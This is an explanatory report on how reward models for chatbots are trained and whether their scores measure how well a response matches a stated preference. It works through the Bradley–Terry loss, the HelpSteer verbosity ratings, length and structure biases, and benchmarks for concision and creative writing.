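# Reward models as measures of how well a response matches a stated preference

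## What a reward model is and how it comes to score a preference

A reward model is a trained model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one or more numbers meant to reflect how people would judge the response. Chatbot developers use reward models mostly in training. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to write responses that score higher. Researchers also use the scores as measurements. When a paper reports that a new method makes responses more concise or more creative, the only evidence may be a higher average score from a reward model. How well that average supports the claim depends on how the reward model was trained to score responses.

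Suppose a user asks "What is the function of mitochondria in a cell?" and adds "be concise", and a program must decide which of two answers fits the request better. One is a single sentence that calls mitochondria the powerhouses of the cell and mentions cellular respiration. The other is long and wrongly describes them as organelles that build proteins from messenger RNA, which is the job of ribosomes. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores of a public reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, for two such answers to the question without the request for concision. The short answer gets 1.23 and the long one −0.92, which is the order the user would want. But the short answer is also the correct one, and as the paper points out, the two scores don't show whether the model responded to correctness, to length or to both.

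In this report, an attribute is a nameable property of a response, such as concision, and a stated preference is an explicit request for an attribute, such as "be concise." Chat products invite such requests. For example, OpenAI lets ChatGPT users pick a personality called Efficient, which it describes as concise and plain.

### From comparisons to a score

The prompt is everything the user sends to the language model, including any remark about style, and the response is the text the model returns. Preference data consist of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label for the preferred one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard names for a pair of responses, "chosen" for the preferred one and "rejected" for the other, and notes that the labels can come from people or from automated checks.

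Developers collect comparisons because people compare responses more reliably than they grade them. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, then asked practising lawyers to assess them. The lawyers' pairwise choices matched the intended ranking far better than their scores against a list of criteria did (a mean rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150), and took less than half the time.

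Most reward models for chatbots still follow the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked responses. For each prompt in the comparison data, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. Each ranking yields one comparison per pair of responses, so ranking four gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI then removed the last layer of a language model, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of next word, and trained the model to output a single number for each response instead. This is called a scalar reward model.

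Turning comparisons into a score takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model then sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a wider gap gives a more lopsided prediction. For the two mitochondria answers the gap is 2.15 and σ(2.15) is about 0.90. Read this way, the scores predict that nine people in ten would pick the short answer.

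Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That means minimising, on average over all pairs in the data, the Bradley–Terry loss:

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

The loss function subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, converts the gap into a probability, and takes the negative logarithm. If the short answer scores 2.15 higher than the long one, the loss is 0.11 when the labeler chose the short answer and 2.26 when the labeler chose the long one. In the second case, the next training step narrows the gap. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

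This formula has no term for concision or any other reason behind a choice. If one labeler picks the short answer because it is right and another picks it because it is short, their choices look the same in the data.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

The loss contains only the gap between two scores for the same prompt. Take any function c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to every score: r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

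r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The two models have the same loss on any set of such pairs, so preference data cannot distinguish between them. For example, adding 100 to the scores 1.23 and −0.92 gives 101.23 and 99.08, which fit the data equally well.

This matters to anyone who combines scores. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of ensembles of reward models, points out that taking the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own c(x). It adds a training term that penalises the squared sum of the two scores in a pair, which keeps them centred near zero.

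Someone measuring a preference can safely use the scores to rank several answers to one question, because the shift c(x) is the same for all of them. The average gap between two methods that answered the same questions is also safe, because c(x) cancels within each question. The loss gives no basis for a cutoff such as "above 1 counts as concise" or for a percentage gain, since both depend on where zero lies. Comparing scores across prompts is also unreliable, and adding "be concise" to the end of the mitochondria question makes it a different prompt. If one answer scores higher under the longer prompt, that alone is not evidence that it suits that prompt better, because c may simply be larger there. The loss does determine the gap between a short and a long answer under each prompt, so a researcher can check whether the request for concision widens that gap.

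In trained models, c(x) is far from random. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to 378 prompts, four per prompt, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and looked up how helpful human annotators had rated them on a scale from 0 to 4. Six public reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences, selected sets with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately generated responses to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged. The average ratings of the selected sets fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The prompt-level part of the score therefore held information about quality, even in models whose loss does not constrain it. This is a useful by-product of training, but training does not guarantee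 it for other models or kinds of prompt.

Training a reward model by regression on ratings fixes the level of its scores. The targets are absolute grades, such as 3 out of 4, so shifting all scores for a prompt by the same amount generally moves them away from the grades and increases the loss.

### Pairwise accuracy

Researchers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred or that is labeled as better. Random guessing gets 50%. Malik and colleagues made the test harder by setting one right response against three wrong ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%. The best model they list for their benchmark of 1,865 prompts averaged 84.1 out of 100 over six categories. It scored lowest, 66.3, on precise instruction following, the category most like a stated preference. Each prompt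 in that category includes a constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", and a program checks which response obeys it.

This kind of accuracy has the same limitation as the loss because it only compares responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched versions of one small model and found that the version with the higher accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%) selected a set of responses that annotators rated 0.118 points lower. Accuracy also doesn't account for the size of the gap between two scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 2.15.

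Disagreement among labelers also limits how high the figure can go. If two labelers judge independently and agree on 73% of pairs, as OpenAI's contractors did, then even a scorer that always picks the majority's choice can match an individual labeler on at most about 84% of pairs. A score in the low eighties may therefore be close to the best possible against single human labels, but it leaves plenty of room for improvement against program-checked constraints.

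### Why researchers want automatic scores

Human judgment is the standard that a reward model is meant to predict, but many comparisons involve too much text for people to judge. *Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that steers a language model towards a user's request, such as "creative" or "concise", while the model is writing. Its main results cover 6,440 questions, four language models, five methods and four preferences, which comes to about 515,000 scores.

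Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of human preference data at about $1.30 per example for annotators' labor alone. Helpfulness data that language models both wrote and labeled cost them about one cent per example. At the human rate, one judgment for each score in the *Amulet* comparison would cost roughly $670,000. Specialists cost more. Yang and colleagues value the attorney time behind their 3,069 judgments at about $48,500, or nearly $16 per judgment.

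The main alternative to a reward model is an LLM judge, a general language model that a researcher prompts to compare or grade responses, without training it for the task. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using LLM judges to evaluate chatbots and found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Banerjee and colleagues ran a similar check on a newer judge. On helpfulness, it agreed with their two annotators 72% and 76% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with each annotator more often (78% and 66%) than they agreed with each other (60%). Each figure comes from only 50 comparisons and both annotators co-wrote the paper, so differences of a few points mean little.

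The distinction between LLM judges and scalar reward models has become less sharp. *RightDiff* (2026) lists a third family alongside them, generative reward models, which write a judgment before giving a preference.

### Three ways to score an attribute

A researcher who wants a number for how well the short mitochondria answer meets the request for concision can get one in three ways.

The simplest way to measure how well a response matches a stated preference is to score it with any scalar reward model and treat a higher reward as a better match. But the reward is based on labelers' overall choices, so a preference such as concision affects it only as much as it influenced those choices.

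Another way to score a preference is to use a multi-attribute reward model, which gives a separate score for each of several named attributes, and read the output, or head, for the attribute that matches the preference. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) present in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, has 19 heads, including one for verbosity, and also combines their scores into a final one. Anyone who cites "the ArmoRM score" therefore has to specify which output they mean. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the helpfulness head for their main analyses, whereas ArmoRM's published benchmark results use the combined score.

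The last way to score a preference is criterion-conditioned scoring, which includes the preference in the scorer's input. For example, a reward model's prompt can include the words "be concise", or a researcher can ask an LLM judge which of two responses is more concise.

Studies mix these approaches. Zhang and colleagues found no reward model made for the preferences they were studying, so they scored responses for every preference with ArmoRM's instruction-following head and also used GPT-4o to judge which response better met the preference. The ArmoRM head can score how well a response meets a request for concision only if its input includes that request, and the published averages suggest that it did. The baseline is a language model that receives the question without any preference, so its answers should be the same whichever preference is being tested. Yet for Mistral-7B, one of the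 four models, the baseline averages 0.41 on one set of questions when the preference is "concise" and 0.27 when it is "verbose". The difference most likely comes from the request in the scorer's input.

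## Amount, match and quality: what an attribute score could mean

An attribute score, such as a "verbosity score", could measure any of three quantities. Amount is how much of the attribute a response has, such as its number of words. Match is how close that amount is to what the user asked for. Quality is how good the response is overall. If a(y) is the amount in response y and t is the target, the amount the user wants, a simple formula for match is −|a(y) − t|. This is 0 when the amount equals the target and falls as the amount moves away from it in either direction.

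Suppose a user asks what mitochondria do and wants the answer in about 50 words. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | Amount (words) | Match (minus the distance from 50) | Quality (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and short | 25 | −25 | 4 |
| B: the requested length, but describes ribosomes | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| C: correct, but makes every point twice | 140 | −90 | 2 |

C has the most words, B best matches the requested length, and A is the best answer. If someone publishes only one of these columns as a "length score", their choice of column determines which answer wins.

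Amount can stand in for match only when all the answers lie on the same side of the target. If the user wants the answer "as short as possible", no answer is below the target, so match is the amount with its sign reversed, and the shortest answer matches best. If the user wants it "as detailed as possible", the most detailed answer matches best. When the target is in the middle, amount ranks the answers wrongly. Averaging makes this worse, because the average can hit the target even when no single answer does. If the target is 50 words, answers of 10 and 90 words average exactly 50, but each misses by 40.

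The formula also treats an answer 20 words too short as no better than one 20 words too long, but users may disagree. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) penalise only excess length in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*. For each of 304 simple prompts, they wrote a reference answer, the shortest that is still correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on a prompt is max(0, L − B), where L is the length of its response and B the length of the reference answer, both in characters. Zero is the best score. They deliberately exclude correctness from the score, so if the reference answer is "Paris", a model that answers "Rome" also scores zero.

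### Verbosity on the HelpSteer scale

Much of the research on verbosity scores relies on human ratings from two datasets by NVIDIA, whose team did not build ArmoRM. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 US annotators rated 37,120 responses on five attributes, each from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) repeated this with about 1,000 annotators, newer language models and 21,362 responses.

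Three of the five attributes have a good end and a bad end. Helpfulness is the overall rating, so it corresponds to quality. Correctness covers factual accuracy and also completeness, meaning that the response includes everything the prompt required. Coherence covers clarity and consistency, and repetition counts against it. The other two attributes are spectrums on which neither end is better as such. Complexity runs from language a child can follow to the language of a specialist, and verbosity runs from succinct to wordy:

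- 0 (succinct): as concise as it can be, with nothing beyond what the prompt requested
- 1 (pretty short): on the short side, though some words or details could still go
- 2 (average length): enough for a full response, neither wordy nor particularly concise
- 3 (moderately long): on the long side, but not yet fully detailed or rambling
- 4 (verbose): particularly long, wordy or detailed, given what the prompt requested

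Annotators had to place each response on this scale relative to what a user would expect from that prompt. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while "yes" followed by a restatement and an explanation is verbose. Two responses of the same length can therefore get different ratings. The rating is an amount a(x, y) that depends on both the prompt x and the response y. Adding a stated preference such as "be concise" to a prompt lowers the length a user would expect, so an annotator who follows the guidelines should then rate the same response as more verbose.

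Other scales leave out the prompt. In the conciseness rubric in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), the rater sees only the response and grades it from 0 (overly wordy) to 5 (succinct), so the score cannot depend on what the user asked for. When Wang and colleagues tested their trained models, they also measured verbosity without using the prompt, by taking the average number of characters per response.

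HelpSteer's verbosity rating takes the prompt into account, but it measures an amount, not how well that amount suits the prompt. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt contains a paragraph about a song and asks whether it includes religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same content gets 2 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness. Another prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a text about blue light. Two summaries with a verbosity of 2 get 4 for helpfulness, while a single sentence copied from the text gets 1 for verbosity and 0 for helpfulness. The most helpful answers therefore had a verbosity of 0 for one prompt and 2 for the other. A verbosity rating is evidence of a match only when someone also specifies the target.

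### How far annotators agreed

In HelpSteer, one annotator rated each response, so the ratings can't show how much annotators agree. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used at least three annotators per response and measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They used quadratic weighted κ, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings of 0 and 4 count sixteen times as heavily as ratings of 0 and 1.

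| Attribute | First collection | After improvements | After the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Annotators agreed much less about verbosity than about helpfulness, even though length seems more objective. This may be partly because the verbosity ratings varied less (a standard deviation of 0.76, against 1.27 for helpfulness), and κ tends to be lower when most responses get similar ratings.

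The later columns also overstate how well annotators agree when using the scale. Some of the improvement came from clearer instructions for edge cases, but the team also collected up to five ratings per response, kept the three that agreed most, and removed annotators who often disagreed with the others. The final filter dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. In total, the team discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement between two new annotators using the same guidelines would probably be lower than 0.548.

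Averaging scores over thousands of responses largely cancels out random disagreement between annotators, but not disagreement about what an attribute's name means. If some annotators count useful detail as verbosity and others count only padding, the average mixes two attributes. A model trained on such ratings, as ArmoRM's verbosity head is, learns to predict that mixture.

### Which end of the scale is good

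Neither end of the verbosity scale is inherently better, so each research team has to choose which end to aim for, and different teams have chosen opposite ends. Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer ratings to train a language model to write responses that match a requested value for each attribute. For their main tests they set verbosity to 4, which the guidelines describe as particularly lengthy and wordy. *ORBIT* (2026), which steers a language model towards several attributes at once without retraining it, uses the same dataset but treats lower verbosity as progress towards a "concise" target.

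A label can even be misleading about what was measured. In the benchmark by Huo and colleagues, which tests whether reward models' internal states encode attributes such as verbosity, the label 1 means "verbose". But when they compare the language models trained with those reward models, the judge's prompt under the heading "Verbosity" is to pick the more concise response, so a high verbosity win rate means that a model's answers were judged more concise. The easier version of the benchmark also merges the HelpSteer ratings 0, 1 and 2 into one class, "succinct and concise". Annotators had rated about 70% of the training examples in that class 2, which means "not particularly concise" under the guidelines.

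Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) mix amount and match within a single grading prompt in *AMoPO*, which presents a method for training a language model on several preferences together. They used GPT-4o to grade the results for verbosity. The prompt opens by describing match, with instructions to "Evaluate alignment between output and intent" and to check the response against the task's goals and restrictions, including style and format. The five grades that follow describe an amount, from 0 for succinct to 4 for verbose, and are the HelpSteer2 verbosity levels almost word for word.

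The two halves of the prompt can lead to different grades. If a user asks for a short answer and gets one that is exactly right, a judge that follows the scale gives it 0, but a judge that takes the opening line as its task and assumes that more alignment means a higher grade gives it 4. The second reading is plausible because the same opening line also introduces the team's correctness prompt, where 4 is the best grade.

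Liu and colleagues then treat lower verbosity as better. Their method, AMoPO, has an average verbosity score of 2.75 with a 7-billion-parameter language model, against 2.86 to 2.95 for three other methods. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it averages 2.68, against 2.81 to 3.05 for the others. If the judge followed the scale, AMoPO's responses were slightly less wordy on a benchmark of 805 general instructions. This isn't evidence of a better match, because the comparison sets no target length for those instructions. The team had people check a sample of responses for helpfulness, correctness and instruction following, but not for verbosity.

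An attribute's definition can also mix an amount with a judgment. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite responses to be better or worse on one attribute at a time, to find out what reward models respond to. They define verbosity as how many relevant details a response includes and whether it is too long. The number of details is an amount, but whether a response is too long is a judgment against some standard. Under this definition, adding a relevant detail to an answer that is already too long makes its verbosity both better and worse.

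### Whether conciseness is low verbosity

Most definitions of conciseness concern waste rather than length, so treating "concise" as the low end of a verbosity scale is convenient but inexact. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a scheme for grading explanations, surveys definitions from education and language technology and settles on three faults: sentences that repeat something, sentences that are off topic, and sentences the reader doesn't need. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) calls an answer concise if removing any word would harm its meaning or accuracy.

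Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, turn the idea into numbers for summaries. They start from a list of key facts, each a short sentence with a single piece of information, and a language model matches those facts to the sentences of the summary. Then

completeness = key facts that appear in the summary / all key facts,

conciseness = sentences that carry a key fact / all sentences.

A separate faithfulness score gives the share of sentences without factual errors. In a worked example, a three-sentence summary covers three of four key facts, so it scores 75% for completeness. Two of its sentences contain those facts, so it scores about 67% for conciseness. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) still uses these two ratios. Three hard cases show how much conciseness in this sense differs from low verbosity, and how much both differ from what a user wants.

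Suppose a user asks whether plant cells have mitochondria and what cells use them for, and gets the answer "Yes." This is a clear 0 for verbosity on the HelpSteer scale, and it also passes the test of having no removable words. If we count one key fact for each half of the question, Song and colleagues' ratios give it 100% for conciseness and 50% for completeness. Only the completeness ratio reflects the missing half. In their introduction, Ghafari and colleagues describe conciseness as the shortest answer that still covers the necessary content, and "Yes." fails that description. But their metric compares an answer only with compressed versions of itself, so it can't detect an omission.

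A long answer can be 100% concise and 100% complete, for example if it gives ten sentences of instructions and every sentence is a necessary step. Its verbosity rating may well be 3 or 4, because under the HelpSteer guidelines, length from "rich and insightful detail" counts the same as length from repetition. HelpSteer2 annotators were also taught that a very long list is usually verbose even if each item is succinct. A user who wanted every step without padding would be happy with this answer, but a researcher who reads low verbosity as conciseness would mark it down.

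HelpSteer2 added a note to the lowest verbosity level that an incorrect answer can still be succinct. One of its examples, a single sentence that blames eczema on a tainted body and soul and recommends spiritual guidance, gets 1 for verbosity and 0 for correctness. In Song and colleagues' worked example, only one of the three sentences is factually correct, but two count towards conciseness. This is sensible for a scale that measures one attribute at a time, though it also means that a method can improve its conciseness score by giving shorter answers that are more often wrong.

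The HelpSteer scale agrees with the waste-based definitions at its low end, where the test is whether anything more could be cut. At its high end, it measures length, regardless of why the response is long. Low verbosity is therefore a reasonable substitute for conciseness only when the responses being compared are equally complete and correct.

Published tests of conciseness metrics can hide this difference. Ghafari and colleagues took answers to questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write a padded version of each, with the same facts and notably more words. Their metric agreed with human annotators about which of two answers was more concise in 90% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the language model behind it. But a plain word count would also pick the right answer when the only difference is filler. The study did not include word count among its baselines, so the result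 doesn't show that the metric detects anything beyond length. A harder test would compare a long answer that has no filler with a short one that leaves something out.

### Creativity

Psychologists usually define creativity as novelty together with value. A creative response has to be original, and it also has to work as a story, a solution or whatever else the user wanted. This definition excludes both a random string of words, which is only novel, and a correct textbook definition, which is only useful.

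This makes creativity harder to put on a scale than verbosity. Length has a unit and a true zero, and anyone can count it. Novelty depends on what a response is compared with, which might be all published stories, the language model's other answers or what one reader happens to have seen. Value depends on the task. A scorer must then combine novelty and value, but the definition includes no rule for doing so, and the choice of rule can change the order. Suppose one story has a novelty of 0.9 and a value of 0.2, and another has 0.5 for both (again, invented numbers). Adding the two numbers puts the first story ahead, 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying them puts the second ahead, 0.25 to 0.18.

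Creativity also has no natural midpoint, because a question about tax deadlines calls for almost no creativity and a request for a poem calls for a good deal. A verbosity of 2, by contrast, means the ordinary length of a full answer, which annotators can judge for any prompt. Volunteers for Open Assistant, an earlier public dataset, rated responses for creativity, and Wang and colleagues report an average of 1.58 on a scale from 0 to 4. That average reflects how the volunteers used the scale, but it does not show whether the responses were less creative than their prompts required.

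Wang and colleagues left creativity out of HelpSteer on the grounds that it helps with some tasks, such as story writing, but adds nothing to others, such as text classification, and can do harm in formal business settings. Their own model had also learned from the Open Assistant ratings, and they set its creativity target to 0 when generating responses for a general benchmark of helpfulness.

A request to "be creative" also calls for more creativity without specifying how much, so t is unknown and match is hard to define. Because value is part of the definition of creativity, a creativity score always partly measures quality. A researcher can lengthen an answer without improving it, but can make a story more creative in this sense only by changing its originality or value. If a method raises a creativity score, the responses may be more original, or they may only be better written.

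### Telling the three apart

An attribute score's name rarely shows whether it measures amount, match or quality, but small changes to the input can. If we keep a long answer fixed and change the request from "be brief" to "be thorough", a score that measures match should go up. A HelpSteer-style verbosity score should go down, because the user now expects more, and a score based on the response alone should not change. If we then add a factual error to the answer without changing its length, amount and match should hardly change, so a score that drops sharply is measuring quality.

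## What a single score says about length and creativity

There is a simple argument that a scalar reward can't measure any single attribute. The model learns from overall choices, made by many labelers for many reasons. Many mixtures of attributes can therefore receive the same score, and the score alone doesn't show which mixture a response has.

### One number, many mixtures

Suppose a reward model's score equals correctness plus half of concision, with both attributes rated from 0 to 4. Real reward models don't contain a formula this simple, but it makes the problem easy to see.

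| Answer | Correctness | Concision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 4 |

All three answers get a reward of 4, although A is as wordy as the scale allows and C is as concise as it allows. Someone who sees only that reward can't work out how concise or how creative the answer is.

Changes in the average reward have the same problem. If a new method raises the average from 3 to 4, its answers may have gained two points of concision or one point of correctness. They may also have gained two points of correctness and lost two of concision, since 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. In that case, a paper that presents the higher reward as evidence of concision is wrong, because the answers became less concise. In practice, nobody knows the formula, and concision might have no effect on the reward or might lower it.

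Pooling different labelers' choices can also hide an attribute they care about. Suppose a short and a long answer are both correct, and the short one leads by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale for 60% of labelers, while the long one leads by 1 for the other 40%. Each labeler then picks their preferred length about 73% of the time, because σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Overall, the short answer wins 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27 ≈ 55% of the time, so a model trained on the pooled choices learns a lead of only about 0.19, even though length matters a good deal to every labeler. If the group splits evenly, the learned lead is zero.

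### When the ranking can still be right

One defense of scalar scores is that researchers often need only a ranking. If two answers are equally correct, correctness doesn't affect the difference between their rewards, which in the example above is half the difference in concision. In a targeted pair, the answers differ in one attribute and are about equal in the rest. If that attribute is concision, the more concise answer gets the higher reward, but only if concision raises the reward, which researchers have to check first. This approach also doesn't help much with answers from two different methods, because they usually differ in many ways at once.

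The prompt can also change how much each attribute counts. For example, a request to "be concise" might raise the weight on concision from 0.5 to 2. Answers A, B and C would then score 4, 7 and 10, so the most concise would rank first. The ranking now reflects the request, but the rewards still don't measure concision alone, because they also include correctness.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests how well real reward models adjust to the prompt in this way. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles. The styles varied along five dimensions, including conciseness, which ranged from terse to verbose. A language model then wrote a separate prompt for each response, designed to make that response the best of the four. For example, in a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse and highly formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal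 definition, and a casual, verbose one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

Each response is the right answer to its own prompt and a wrong answer to the other three, so a model that ranked the responses the same way for every prompt would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four exactly 25% of the time. The best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, got 69.97% of pairs right and picked the best of four 49.16% of the time, so its rewards clearly depend on the preference in the prompt. Its ranking also depends on how the preference is worded. When Zhou and Li phrased the same request in three ways, the model ranked the four responses identically only 57.95% of the time.

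These figures don't show how well the model handles a request for concision in particular, because the four responses to a task always differ along several dimensions. Language models wrote all the responses and tailored prompts, and real users may word their preferences less clearly.

### How far reward follows length

Researchers suspect length of influencing rewards more often than any other attribute. An early study by Singhal and colleagues, cited in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), found that length correlates with the preferred label in preference data. But this correlation can't show that length itself raises the reward, because long answers may also be more detailed or better formatted. RM-Bench (2024), one of the later tests designed to separate style from content, checks whether reward models detect subtle changes in content and whether style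 biases their scores.

The most direct method is to edit a response and score it again. Jiang and colleagues did this for 15 attributes. In one example, a vaguer version of advice about school exams received a lower reward but still scored higher than the alternative response, while a version that encouraged cheating scored lower than the alternative.

The difficulty is to change only one thing. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, wanted to know how much a reward model's score changes if a response gains an attribute and stays the same in every other way. If y(1) is the response with the attribute and y(0) the same response without it, the quantity they want is the average of

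r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)).

The researchers asked GPT-4o to make responses longer or shorter without changing anything else, but GPT-4o also tends to correct typos and tidy the text. So they had it rewrite each response twice. It made a short response long and then short again, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. GPT-4o had tidied both, so the effect of the tidying should cancel out.

They checked this on film reviews with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers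 the score by two points.

Measuring the effect of length by comparing two rewrites, instead of the original and one rewrite, makes a large difference. One answer in the paper's data, about the controls of video games, is carelessly typed and gets 0.117 from ArmoRM. GPT-4o's longer version gets 0.155. When GPT-4o shortens that version again, the result still gets 0.147, so about four fifths of the gain came from something other than length. The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers of this kind. ArmoRM, whose final score includes a correction for verbosity, scores the longer rewrite higher in five of them and the shorter one higher in three.

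Across the three reward models they tested, Reber and colleagues found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested. They conclude that the length bias may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. Their method assumes that rewriting introduces the same unwanted changes in both directions. That assumption is hard to meet for length, because lengthening a response often adds facts and shortening it often removes them.

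Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewriting but also asked people which version they preferred. They collected three human judgments on each pair of answers to 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. On average, four scalar reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. With about 90 usable pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points, much less than the 26-point gap. The study's three LLM judges also differed from people in their choices on length.

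These results are compatible with those of Reber and colleagues. A rate of 60.1% is only ten points above chance, so the effect of length on the reward can be small and still be the opposite of what people want.

The edits weren't perfect either. In the paper's illustration, a one-line answer about the benefits of exercise becomes a stiff sentence about "muscular fortification" and cortisol, with an added recommendation to exercise at least 30 minutes a day. People who rejected such answers may have disliked the wording more than the length.

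### When favouring length is a bias

A strong tendency in the rewards isn't always a bias. When Bharadwaj and colleagues edited answers to be more structured, for example by turning prose into a list, the reward models gave the structured version the higher score in 89.5% of pairs. This tendency was far stronger than the one for length, but people chose the structured version about as often as the models did. If reward models are meant to predict what people choose, their scores were about right for lists, though wrong for padded answers.

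A reward model can predict average choices without bias and still be a poor measure of how well a response matches a stated preference. If a user asks for plain prose or the shortest possible answer, a model that perfectly reproduces the average person's liking for lists will tend to rank the answers wrongly, unless the request in the prompt changes its scores.

Both kinds of error can start in the training data. All four scalar models had learned from the same collection of preference pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of those pairs. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon. The imbalance for jargon is slight, but on the edited pairs the models scored the version with more jargon higher 47.5% of the time, while people preferred it only 20.9% of the time.

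*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a collection of short stories from Reddit, contains a more direct test, because the researchers retrained the same small model on changed data. In the raw data, readers preferred the longer story in 65.25% of pairs. A model trained on these pairs strongly favoured longer stories, giving them the higher score in most cases. It had learned a real tendency in readers' choices and applied it almost as a rule. On a test set in which longer and shorter stories win equally often, its accuracy levelled off at 70%.

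Developers can reduce a reward model's preference for long answers by adding training pairs in which the padded response loses. With 1,000 such pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues cut the share of comparisons in which the longer answer scored higher by 15.2 points, to about 45%. Yet disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0. A reward model can therefore favour the longer answer nearly as often as people do, but in different pairs from the ones where people favour it.

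### Tests on creative writing

To test reward models on creativity, researchers need pairs of texts that people have ranked and in which neither text loses simply because it contains a mistake. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 such pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every writing request. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for factual inconsistencies, grammatical errors that made them hard to understand, or clear failures to follow the request. Trained annotators then rated responses from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative and fit to publish. The team kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the order and the scores differed by at least one point.

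Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%, both barely above chance. Three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose, did better, averaging 64.6% over both languages. The 81.8% accuracy reported for them in the abstract is the English score of the best one, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B.

The scalar models' results are mostly weak, but they don't show that scalar models in general do no better than chance. RM-Mistral-7B, which scored the mitochondria answers, got 62.6% in English, far above what guessing would produce on 1,200 pairs. Another of the four, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics. Its English results are identical to those of the much larger Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in seven of eight genres, which suggests a mistake in the published table.

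Ying and colleagues also emphasise that accuracy varies widely between genres. On Chinese poetry, one scalar model got 18.2% and another 81.8%. Nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, so they probably come from 11 pairs, of which the two models got 2 and 9 right. With so few pairs, much of the variation could be chance.

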